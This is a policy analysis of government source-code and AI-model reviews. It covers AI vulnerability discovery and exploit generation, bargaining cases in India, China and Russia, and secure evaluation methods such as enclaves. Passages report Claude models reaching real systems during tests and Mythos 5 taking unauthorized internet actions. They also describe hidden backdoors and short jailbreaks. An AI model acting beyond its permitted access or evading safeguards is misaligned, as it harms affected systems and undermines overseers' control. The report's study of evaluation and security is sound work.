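The largest controlled test was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025, in which seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. The scored part contained 63 vulnerabilities in open-source programs of up to 4.9 million lines. The organizers had written most of these flaws for the contest, so that the models could not have been trained on them.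 By DARPA's count, the systems together found 54.

The final took just under six days, which may be shorter than many clean-room visits. But each scored program came with ready-made test code that fed it inputs and made crashes easy to detect, and a vendor might not provide such code.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was a further advance. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how they used it:

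1. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer.
2. The model ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Many copies of the model then searched different files, starting with the likeliest. Each one read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check.
4. Another copy of the model reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

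A thousand of these searches on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the computer remotely. Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities in all. Its outside experts checked 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

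This suggests that AI has largely removed the limit on how much code a reviewer can cover in a short visit. A team of engineers could read only a small part of Windows, but an agency with enough computers could have AI examine every important file.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's program for securing important software also provided up to $100 million in AI credits, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This fits Anderson's model, in which earlier testing makes the next flaw harder to find.

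Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that if AI keeps finding flaws as long as people keep paying for it, defenders have to spend more on the search than attackers do. A government that has the source code can probably find each flaw for less money than one that doesn't.

AI also makes a remembered flaw more useful. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave models 898 known flaws, along with the source code, and two hours to turn each one into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, with 15. An inspector who could spot a flaw but not exploit it used to need a specialist's help, and AI can now do some of the specialist's work.

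### What AI finds in binaries

A government may not need the source code if AI can find the same flaws in a copy of the product the government already owns. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on closed-source software. The model reconstructed plausible source code from a binary, searched it for flaws, and checked them against the original binary. It found vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems, including some that let an attacker shut down servers remotely or take full control of smartphones. Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities the model found or how much the searches cost, so the results are hard to compare with those for source code.

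In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), three AI systems searched 20 Windows components without source code. Each found 49 to 64 vulnerable functions, with 2 to 17 false alarms. Two were ordinary coding assistants that anyone could buy. Those two had much more trouble proving the flaws were real, because they lacked specialized tools for running the components. *Veritas* (2026) also concludes that AI works more reliably on binaries when other software first traces how data moves through the program and someone then runs the program to confirm each flaw.

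The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could break into systems, which is closer to what an intelligence service wants. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version completed the attack in six of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the tests did not measure how much source code would have helped.

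Binary analysis could also help honest governments. A ministry that examines the binary is examining the program it will run, so it doesn't have to prove that the program was built from the source code it was shown.

### Whether AI raises or lowers the cost of disclosure

AI therefore increases the security risk of a review by helping visitors find more flaws in a short time, but it also reduces how much risk the review adds, because they can use AI to find flaws without visiting.

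The evidence for the first effect is stronger. AI systems have found many confirmed flaws in source code, at a known cost and in less time than a typical inspection takes. But this matters only if visitors are allowed to bring AI tools. A vendor is unlikely to let them send its code over the internet to an AI company, so they would need a model that runs on a computer in the room.

Such models exist. Lbath and colleagues found that models with freely downloadable weights had become as independent at finding and confirming flaws as the leading systems of late 2025. So a government shut out of Mythos, whose release Anthropic restricted, could still bring a capable tool.

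The second effect is real, but nobody knows how large it is. In the firewall example, if AI left binaries only twice as hard to search as source code, the government's advantage would fall from four times to two. Any intelligence service can obtain the binaries of popular products such as Windows and study them for years, so a visit to read the source code without AI tools probably adds little to what the service could find at home.

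Source code should matter more for unusual products. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI is probably weakest on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and the programs inside medical devices. Source code matters most for cloud services, because customers never receive the binaries.

Vendors can use AI too, and they have the source code all year. If the firewall maker's AI systems did the equivalent of 75,000 hours of human searching and the company fixed the flaws they found, the visiting government would need 1,000 hours to find a flaw instead of 250, and other attackers would need 4,000. A vendor that plans to admit visitors with AI tools should run the best models it can get on the code first.

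The most useful missing experiment would give one AI model the same budget to search the same programs, first with only the binary and then with the source code as well. The difference in confirmed flaws would measure how much a vendor gives away by disclosing its source. The experiment should cover planted backdoors as well as ordinary mistakes, and it should be repeated under clean-room rules, with limited time and no internet connection. Without these results, a vendor can't tell whether AI has made disclosing its code more dangerous overall.

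## Who gave way: bargaining between states and vendors

A vendor has to decide whether access to the market is worth the security risk of showing its code, and the government has to decide whether to insist, because a vendor that refuses may leave. In the public disputes since 2009, governments usually gave way when their own banks or phone companies needed the foreign product. Vendors gave way when the government could buy from someone else, or when they were already losing sales.

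### The vendor's private choice

Suppose a government tells the firewall maker from the earlier examples to show its source code or stop selling in the country. The company would make $30 million in profit there. It sees a 10% chance that someone will misuse what the reviewers learn, and misuse would do $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $50 million. The company would bear a fifth of that, $10 million, in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. Firewall users elsewhere would bear the other $40 million.

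The company gains $20 million by agreeing (30 minus 10), but the company and everyone else together lose $20 million (30 minus 50). Even careful managers can make this choice if they leave out costs that fall on other people.

The calculation also leaves out what the requesting state gains from reading the code. If its ministries got reassurance worth more than $20 million, agreeing would be the right choice for everyone after all. Nobody has a good way to price that reassurance, which limits what we can conclude from the example.

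The company would refuse if it bore more than 60% of the harm, because its share would then exceed $30 million. It would also refuse if home-state law made agreeing expensive enough. For example, if it had to tell the Pentagon about the review and expected to lose American contracts worth $25 million in profit, agreeing would leave it $5 million worse off. A trade agreement that forbids the demand would let it earn the full $30 million without showing anything, unless the government found another reason to keep it out. A joint refusal with other vendors could have the same result if it made the government drop the demand.

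If better controls on the review cut the chance of misuse to 5%, the expected harm would fall to $25 million, and everyone together would gain $5 million from an agreement.

### When a rival will agree

Suppose two firewall makers each earn $30 million in the country when the government makes its demand. If only one agrees, it takes over the other's customers and earns $60 million, minus its $10 million share of the expected harm.

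| One company's result, in millions of dollars | Rival agrees | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company agrees | 20 | 50 |
| Company refuses | 0 | 30 if the government backs down, otherwise 0 |

The vendors face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by agreeing, whatever its rival does, so both agree and earn $20 million each. If both had refused and the government had backed down, each would have kept $30 million.

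A joint refusal makes sense only if the government is likely to back down. With these numbers, the chance has to be above two thirds, because each company could get $20 million by giving in, which is two thirds of $30 million. A government that can manage without either company has little reason to back down.

A law in the companies' home country can keep both from agreeing to disclose their code. If the fine for disclosure were more than $50 million, neither would gain by agreeing, whatever the other company or the requesting state did. But if the rival is based in another country with no such law, it will agree and take the whole market. A trade rule binds the requesting state instead. If it protects both companies, each keeps its $30 million, but few of the governments that make these demands have signed one.

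### India's telecom rules of 2010

Fearing that Chinese companies would use their network equipment for spying, India held up imports for eight months from late 2009. In July 2010 its telecom department issued new rules requiring foreign makers to make their source code and network designs available to the government, allow regular inspections and hire Indian engineers. If there was a security breach, the phone company would owe 500 million rupees (then about $10.8 million) plus the full value of the contract, according to Kinetz (2010), *India allows telecom imports after 8-month ban*.

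ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, agreed to hand over its code. IT World Canada reported that Huawei indicated it would follow the rules rather than lose business, while Ericsson objected to some of the clauses. American trade groups worried that Chinese companies would squeeze out Western ones because they were more willing to disclose their code, as the competition model predicts. India was also in an awkward position, because the companies it distrusted were the first to comply.

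But the Western vendors didn't follow. Eleven American trade groups asked Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, to get the rules suspended (Tech Wire Asia's *Tough Indian telecom rules spark foreign backlash*). Vendors also argued that they could not legally hand over all the code because their products contained parts licensed from other companies. India's prime minister told the telecom department to look for an alternative to depositing the code in escrow, according to *India’s New Telecom Regulations* by the law firm Kelley Drye.

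After several delays, India issued a new regulation in May 2011 that no longer required contracts to include source code. Inside U.S. Trade's *India Scraps Telecom Rules Opposed By U.S., But Some Questions Remain* (2011) put the stalled contracts at more than $1 billion. An industry source thought the loss of those contracts was probably the main reason India retreated, more than foreign pressure. The source had an interest in making the rules look self-defeating, but the explanation is believable because India had more than 600 million phone subscriptions and urgently needed faster networks. ZTE could hardly replace all the Western suppliers, since suspicion of Chinese equipment was the reason for the rules.

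India gave way only in part. The new regulation required all testing to take place in India, and it still referred to the old contract terms, so the government could bring them back after a serious breach.

### China's bank rules and IBM's code room

In September 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to use more "secure and controllable" technology. Detailed guidelines followed in December and included the filing of source code, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2015). Banks had to report their plans by March 15, 2015, and start carrying them out by April 1 (Euro2day's *China eases back on plans to regulate bank technology*).

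The regulator suspended the guidelines in a notice dated April 13. Thirty-one foreign trade associations had been asking for the suspension, and Premier Li Keqiang told US commerce secretary Penny Pritzker about the decision in person. USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* reported that a Chinese official gave the associations a vague reason, that parts of the guidelines did not fit China's national principles.

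Chinese banks probably mattered as much as the Americans. The notice cited proposals from financial institutions, which may have been a polite way to retreat under foreign pressure, but the banks had good reason to object. They ran critical operations on IBM servers and Oracle databases, and Gene Cao, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Reuters that if domestic equipment failed, the banks would get the blame rather than the regulator (Gulf Times).

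Six months later IBM made a deal of its own. Dou (2015) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *IBM Allows Chinese Government to Review Source Code* that IBM had begun letting officials from China's industry ministry read the code of some products in a secure room. American companies' sales in China had suffered since Edward Snowden's leaks, and Forrester valued the country's technology market at $136 billion that year. A senior IBM executive reportedly said in Beijing that the company needed government support to keep growing in China.

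In doing so, IBM broke the united front that the American government and some companies had tried to present, and Fortune (2015) wrote that others might follow. Export Law Blog's *Beijing’s Review of U.S. Software Risks Export Woes for Those Who Allow It* (2015) warned that such reviews could get companies into trouble under American export rules. The United States does not appear to have punished IBM.

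China had failed to get source code from all bank suppliers through a general rule, but it then gained access to some code by dealing with IBM alone. IBM conceded much less than it would have by filing a copy, and may have given up little more than the principle that a government can review its code. Officials could read the code only during visits, and a source told Reuters that they had to use an IBM security application (iTnews' *IBM letting governments review its source code*). Dou's sources doubted that anyone could search a whole product for backdoors that way.

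### Apple's refusal in China

In April 2016 Apple's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, testified to Congress under oath that Chinese authorities had asked for the company's source code within the previous two years. "We refused," he said (Fortune, 2016). He was answering American police officials, who had suggested that Apple quietly helped Beijing while refusing to help the FBI unlock an iPhone (South China Morning Post, *Apple refused to hand over source code to China*). Sewell had an obvious motive to deny handing over the code, but lying to Congress would have been a crime, and no public evidence contradicts him.

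Apple had a great deal to lose in Greater China, which brought in about $59 billion, a quarter of its revenue, in its 2015 financial year. The private-choice model can still explain the refusal, because Apple would have borne a large share of any harm. The same code runs on iPhones everywhere, and Apple sells them partly on privacy. But the model can explain almost any decision this way unless somebody measures the harm beforehand.

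Apple made other concessions to China instead. In 2014 it began storing Chinese users' data on servers in mainland China, and in early 2015 it reportedly accepted government security reviews of its products (Fortune (2015)). In 2016 Chinese regulators shut down its iTunes store, and its sales were sliding (Fortune (2021)). The news site The Information later reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, signed a secret agreement in 2016 to support China's economy and technology with investments and purchases worth an estimated $275 billion. By 2021 the iPhone was the top-selling smartphone in China.

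Apple did not hand over its source code, but it probably made other concessions for access to the Chinese market. China also had reason not to push harder, because Apple's suppliers employed huge numbers of people in Chinese factories.

### India's camera tests

India was firmer about security cameras. Since April 9, 2025, makers of internet-connected cameras have had to submit new models to government laboratories before selling them. Companies test their own source code with software tools and submit the reports. A laboratory can ask for the code itself if a camera communicates through the company's own protocol instead of a standard one like Wi-Fi. Officials can also inspect factories abroad.

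Six days before the deadline, Indian officials met 17 manufacturers, including Hanwha of South Korea, Motorola Solutions of the United States and Bosch of Germany. Many said they weren't ready, but the officials refused to wait, according to Aaj News' *India’s alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025), a Reuters investigation based on minutes and company emails. The officials had already postponed the deadline once, from October 2024 (Counterpoint Research).

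The delays the companies had predicted soon followed. India had 15 laboratories, which could handle 28 applications at a time. By late May, 342 applications were pending, and the laboratories had finished testing for only 35 of them. Only one of those 35 came from a foreign company. A shopkeeper in Delhi said his revenue had halved in a month.

India could put up with this because it had its own supplier. CP Plus, an Indian company, held 48% of a market worth $3.5 billion in 2024, while the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua together held 30%. Krishnan (2026), in *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*, adds that cameras are fairly simple products and buyers care little about the brand. Indian makers wrote their own software and replaced Chinese chips with Taiwanese ones.

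Chinese makers offered to comply but still lost access to the Indian market. Xiaomi said officials had held up its application until it supplied more details about two contract manufacturers in China, and from April 2026 India barred Chinese companies from selling cameras in the country. Krishnan puts Indian companies' share of the market at 80% as of 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures unless the Chinese share collapsed within months, but domestic companies clearly gained.

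### India's phone standards of 2026

The 83 phone security standards that Reuters described in January 2026 would have been a much larger test, affecting Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi. The companies objected to source-code review and to other requirements. Their association, MAIT, argued that regular malware scans would drain batteries, phones had no room for a year of activity logs, and waiting for officials to approve updates was impractical (Dawn).

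The IT ministry responded the same day, denying that it was proposing to force phone makers to share source code and promising to consider industry concerns "with an open mind" (Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026)). The government's fact-checking account called the report "fake", according to The Wire. The ministry then cancelled a January 13 meeting with the companies (Business Recorder's *India’s smartphone security proposal faces backlash over privacy concerns* (2026)).

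A day later, MAIT backed the government, saying that an official memo of June 18, 2025, had overruled any requirement to share source code. Inside U.S. Trade had described a similar retreat 14 years earlier. MAIT's support was odd because Reuters had seen a confidential MAIT paper that called source-code review "not possible". According to The Week's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026), MAIT now described its internal documents as material for discussion among members.

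The most likely explanation is that nearly everyone had been arguing about an old text. The April 2023 phone standard required companies to supply their source code and laboratories to review it, but India never enforced the requirement, according to the law firm note in Chambers. The June 2025 memo replaced the review with a company's own test report, which could leave out intellectual property but had to count vulnerabilities by severity. The Hindu's *No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026) found signs that the industry, too, had been working from the earlier version. Phones were exempt from the certification scheme at the time anyway.

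India had made the same change for network equipment. Grover (2025), in *Govt drops demand for telco gear source code*, described it as a relief for Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco, which had been alarmed by a notification that February, and a setback for Indian makers. If officials suspect a flaw after a breach, a company must still hand over its full test reports and cooperate with the telecom department's source-code testing unit.

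So the demand for phone source code had officially ended almost seven months before it made headlines, and nothing public suggests that India has revived it. The denial was apparently right about the code, but "fake" was too strong, since the ministry's own December document recorded meetings with phone makers about the security requirements. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, noted that the 2023 standard was still on a government website (*Is the government seeking phones' source code?*). It is less clear what became of the rules on logs and updates.

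India had no domestic phone brand that could replace the foreign ones, and none of the big companies publicly broke with the others. In December 2025 the government had also withdrawn an order to install a state security app on every phone. Apple had made clear that it would not comply, according to industry sources cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and opposition politicians and privacy groups had protested. Apple sold only about 5% of the phones in India, but by then it made roughly a fifth of its iPhones there, which probably gave it more influence than its sales did.

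### Substitutes, rivals and home states

| Dispute | What was at stake | Did a rival agree? | Did the home state step in? | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, telecom equipment, 2009–11 | Over $1 billion in stalled contracts | ZTE did, and Huawei said it would | Yes, the United States | India |
| China, bank technology, 2014–15 | Bank sales, within a $136 billion technology market | None known | Yes, the United States | China |
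| China and IBM, 2015 | Growth in the same market | Microsoft had an older agreement | The US government opposed such demands but did not stop IBM | IBM |
| China and Apple, 2014–16 | About $59 billion in yearly sales | IBM and Microsoft, for other products | No public sign | China on source code; Apple on data storage and security reviews |
| India, cameras, 2025 | A $3.5 billion market | CP Plus, an Indian company | China complained | The vendors |
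| India, phones, 2023–26 | A market of nearly 750 million phones | None known | No public sign | India |

The availability of substitutes to the government fits these outcomes better than market size does. India could replace foreign cameras but not foreign phones or all of its Western network equipment, and Chinese banks could not quickly replace IBM and Oracle. The competition model explains why ZTE agreed in 2010, but it wrongly predicts that Ericsson would follow, because it assumes that a company that agrees can take the whole market. India did not trust ZTE enough for that.

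The effect of support from home states is harder to judge. The United States intervened in two disputes that its companies won, but it tends to intervene for industries in which its companies are strong, and other countries find those industries' products hardest to replace. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of American support from the effect of having a product that is hard to replace. American industry evidently values this support. In October 2025, the Telecommunications Industry Association's *2026 NTE and Section 1377 Comments* (2025) asked the government to keep pushing back against source-code mandates by "China and others".

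Domestic manufacturers, by contrast, have a reason to oppose concessions, because they gain when foreign rivals can't meet a rule. When Indian officials considered giving foreign makers of broadband equipment more time for security tests, one industry figure complained that local companies would have to share the market even though they were ready to comply (Outlook Business' *DoT Extends Deadline for Mandatory Testing of Broadband Gears Until Dec 31*).

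Public disputes also make vendors look more resistant than they are, because a company that agrees to a review has no reason to announce it. Outsiders learned of most Russian reviews only because reporters searched certification records.

### Surveys of companies in China

Surveys can catch some of the quiet cases, although the best-known ones asked about technology transfer in general, not source code. The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai surveyed 434 companies in 2018, and 21% said they had felt pressure to transfer technology. The figure was 44% in aerospace and 41% in chemicals. In the European Union Chamber of Commerce's 2019 survey, which had 585 respondents, 20% said they had felt compelled to transfer technology, up from 10% two years earlier.

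The US government relied on similar evidence in its Section 301 report of March 2018, which it used to justify tariffs on Chinese goods. The report cited a 2017 survey by the US-China Business Council in which 19% of companies reported a direct request to transfer technology to China in the past year. A third of these companies named the central government as a source of the request, and a quarter named a local government. The council had only about 200 members, so the 19% was at most about 40 companies. The report also drew on testimony and interviews, and concluded that Chinese officials often applied pressure orally, through joint-venture requirements and licensing.

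All three organizations were lobbying for better treatment in China, and their members knew that a high number would help. A company might also describe a joint venture as forced when it had agreed to it in order to enter the market. The European figure doubled just as the trade war drew attention to the subject, and that attention may have changed how companies answered as well as what happened to them.

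Other biases lower the number. Companies feared retaliation if they complained, and those that had refused and left China were not surveyed. A substantial minority probably felt some pressure, but the surveys can't show how many gave way or how many of the requests involved source code.

### What the Russian reviews bought

In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon described a problem with such deals that he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a mining company builds a mine, the host government has to offer it good terms. Once the mine is paid for, the company can't move it, and the government can demand more.

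A software vendor has less money tied up in physical assets, but it can't take back what a reviewer has learned. It discloses its code at the start, while the sales come year by year and the government can stop them. Western vendors in Russia were in this position. SAP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both let Russia review important products in 2016. By then, Russian state bodies already had to buy domestic software from an official register unless the register had no suitable equivalent, so the market was closing to foreign vendors while they were still showing their code.

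After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Cisco stopped selling in Russia and later left. That spring the Russian certification agency suspended dozens of certificates for Western products because the vendors no longer supported them. The 2016 reviews therefore secured at most six years of sales, and Symantec, which refused a review that year, gave up sales over the same period. None of these companies has published what it earned from certified products, but the amounts were probably modest for the largest vendors. Cisco's sales in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine combined were about 1% of its revenue.

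This does not quite fit Vernon's pattern, because the vendors left and Russia did not have to pressure them. The Indian camera dispute fits better, because Hikvision and Dahua had built up their sales for years before India changed the terms. IBM also fits reasonably well, since it had decades of business in China to protect. The Chinese bank rules contradict the model, because the banks had built their systems around foreign equipment, so the vendors' past sales made the vendors harder to remove.

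The firewall maker can include this risk in its calculations. If the $30 million arrives as $5 million a year for six years, and the government closes the market after two, the company will have earned $10 million. That only just covers its share of the expected harm, and its customers elsewhere still bear their $40 million share.

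## How access to an AI model differs from access to source code

A person can learn a lot about a program by reading its source code, but almost nothing about an AI model by reading its weights, so a government that wants to test a foreign model has to run it. The developer's worst risk is also different, because anyone who copies the weights has the finished product. Engineers are therefore trying to build machines that let a tester run a model without copying it.

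### From queries to a copy of the weights

A ministry might want to know whether a foreign chatbot could help an amateur get through its firewalls. It could ask the developer for any of five kinds of access.

Every customer already has query access to the released model. If the chatbot refuses to help, the ministry learns that the safeguards worked against its questions, but not whether the model could have helped. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of queries can make results statistically weak, and that testers can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A model with a backdoor might misbehave only when given one particular phrase, which the ministry would be unlikely to type. Querying the model also reveals the ministry's questions to the developer.

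The developer can instead offer query access with safeguards removed, either by switching off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers or by supplying a version that it never trained to refuse. The ministry can then tell whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or has it but refuses to use it. But a tester could use this version for a real attack, or lose control of it by accident. Unlike source code viewed on a clean-room screen, a running model can take actions on other computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models being tested without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. In August Britain's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of its tests.

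Access to internal states shows the tester what the model computes between the question and the answer, including the probability it assigns to each possible next word. If the model assigns the right attack command a 2% probability, the ministry would probably miss it in a single try. If the ministry can see that probability, it can calculate that an amateur would have a better than even chance of getting the command within 50 tries. Some developers also let testers fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further on their own examples, which can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. However, outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, rates permission to alter a model as the riskiest kind of access, because a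 tester could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. A developer can contain much of this risk by giving testers a separate copy on its own machines and deleting it afterwards.

With supervised use of the weights, the tester can run any analysis on machines that belong to the developer or a neutral party, but can't take the weights away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. The ministry could look for hidden abilities throughout the model, and would also learn a good deal about its design. Charnock and colleagues warn that very detailed readings might let a tester reconstruct some of the weights, so the developer has to control what leaves the machines as well as who uses them.

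A developer gives the most access by handing over a copy of the weights. The ministry can then test the model for as long as it likes without the developer watching, but anyone who takes the copy from the ministry can do the same. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Testers can rarely do more than query a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reports that deeper access is very limited and depends on the developer's discretion. Testers also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

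### Why a reading room does not work for weights

An engineer reading a firewall's source code can find the line where a programmer forgot to check the length of a message. A model's weights contain no equivalent line, because training adjusts them together and no single number means "refuse to help with hacking". Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take an engineer about 32,000 years, and the engineer would still not know how the model answers a question.

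Researchers can look inside a model for patterns, such as those that accompany lying, but most such methods examine internal states that exist only while the model is processing something. A clean room for models therefore needs computers that can run them, and visitors need enough time on those computers to try many questions.

A reading room would still work for the material around the model, including its training code, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the training data, and the developer's test reports. This material can explain a puzzling result. The chatbot might have refused the ministry's question only because the system prompt told it to, in which case a customer who can change the prompt might get an answer. The material can also help a rival. Hurel and colleagues rate access to training data as a high risk because it shows how to build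 a similar model.

Supervision protects a model's weights better than it protects source code, because a reviewer in a clean room can remember a vulnerability but not a trillion numbers. A tester can still easily remember a jailbreak, since a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards may be only a sentence long.

### Code and models compared

| Question | Source code | AI model | Reason for the difference |
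|---|---|---|---|
| Does reading it reveal how it behaves? | Largely, given enough time | Hardly at all | Programmers write code for people to read, while training produces weights |
| Can a thief use a stolen copy at once? | Mainly to look for flaws or copy ideas | Yes, with suitable chips and software | Customers usually have the binary already, but not the weights |
| Can the vendor patch a flaw? | Usually, by changing a few lines | Quickly, but often incompletely | Nobody can point to the weights that cause the problem |
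| Can the vendor recall a leaked copy? | No, but it becomes less useful as the product changes | No, and it keeps working as before | A thief uses old code against current products, but can run old weights directly |
| Can rivals learn from queries alone? | They can see what the program does, but must write their own | Yes, by training on the answers | A model's answers are also training material |
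| Can the tester confirm that the tested version is the one in use? | Yes, if the vendor can prove build equivalence | Seldom, without special hardware | The model usually runs on the developer's servers |

The advice to report flaws to the vendor first also applies to AI models. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to their models, and that the researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities. A developer that hosts its own model can install a fix for every user at once, whereas firewall customers may take weeks to install a patch. But the fix may block only the reported jailbreak and similar prompts, so an attacker can try rewording the request.

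A developer cannot fix a copy of a model that has been stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many safeguards are in the weights, and that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model. The thief would also save the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train the most advanced models.

### What rivals learn by asking

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. The NSA, the FBI and CISA have warned about it (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They said six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

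The case for refusing a government ordinary query access is weaker because anyone who can open an account can already query the model. A government tester adds to the risk if it can query a model before release, send far more queries than a customer could, or read reasoning that the developer normally hides. The developer can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious patterns and forbid the tester from training a model on the answers. Like the clean-room ban on copying, these controls would hardly affect a ministry that only wants assurance.

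### Testing inside an enclave

A developer that lets outsiders test its model usually learns their questions. It might then train the model on them, even by accident, which would make later scores unreliable. A government's questions may also be secret, for example if they concern weapons. The tester could keep its questions private by running the model on its own machines, but it would need a copy of the weights.

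Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried to protect both sides with an enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, a process known as attestation. The test works roughly as follows:

1. One side rents the enclave, and both check its fingerprint before sending anything.
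2. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester sends its questions and scoring code.
3. Each side reads and approves the other's code. It can black out secret passages in its own, but software checks that those passages use only functions that can't send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

The auditing institute AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The protection adds less than 5% to the computing, according to a figure from the chipmaker Nvidia cited by Trask and colleagues. Legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles than the added computing. The method had advanced considerably since 2024, when OpenMined, the nonprofit that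 develops the software, tried it with Anthropic and AISI on GPT-2, an old public model, with a five-row sample of test data.

The pilot had serious limits, and AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. Google could not rebuild Gemini from open components in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce some of the enclave's system software exactly, much like Huawei's problem with build equivalence. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the fingerprint. Enclaves are supposed to protect users from a cloud provider, but here the provider was also the company being tested.

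The location of the machine matters, as it did for source code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers have made enclaves fast partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. If the machine is in a ministry's basement, its engineers might open it and extract the weights. If it is in the developer's data center, the developer might extract the ministry's questions. A data center run by a company that both sides trust would be better, especially if each side could send someone to watch the machine.

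Flash Lite is a small model that fits on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to these models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an auditor with trustworthy results from one chip may still learn too little about a system that uses many.

Encrypted computation could remove the need to trust the chip. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, so a developer could run its model on the ministry's questions without seeing them. Neither the 2024 trial nor the Gemini pilot used it. Charnock and colleagues think privacy tools of this general kind must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large computations. For now, enclaves are more practical for testing large models.

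### Whether customers get the model that passed

A ministry that approves a model also wants to know that its citizens are using that same model. Developers often change their models, sometimes between an outside test and release. They can also change the system prompt or filters, which may alter the model's answers just as much.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino, 2025) proposes running the test in an enclave and publishing the signed result in a public register. A user's software could then check that it was connected to the model that passed. Microsoft already sells a cloud service that does part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service runs models in enclaves and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt. But the method is still far from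 routine. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) lists, among subjects the government might research, ways to verify that a system runs exactly the approved weights.

Such a check would stop the developer from secretly switching versions of a model after the review, as independently signed updates could for antivirus software. Like those updates, it would cause delays and could miss backdoors.

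### How well developers protect weights

The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercriminals, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers working for governments. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's objection that RAND made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its own risk report in August that its safeguards did not cover skilled insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer could stop such attackers.

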